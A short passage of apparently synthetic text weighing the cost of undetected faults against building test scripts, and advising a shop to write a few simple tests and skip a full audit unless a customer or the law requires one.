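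If each undetected fault costs only $5,000 a year, the shop would lose an average of $30,000 a year over three years without any checks, about what the full set of scripts would cost to build and maintain. The shop would do better to write two or three simple tests for the most likely faults and skip the audit, unless a customer or the law requires one.
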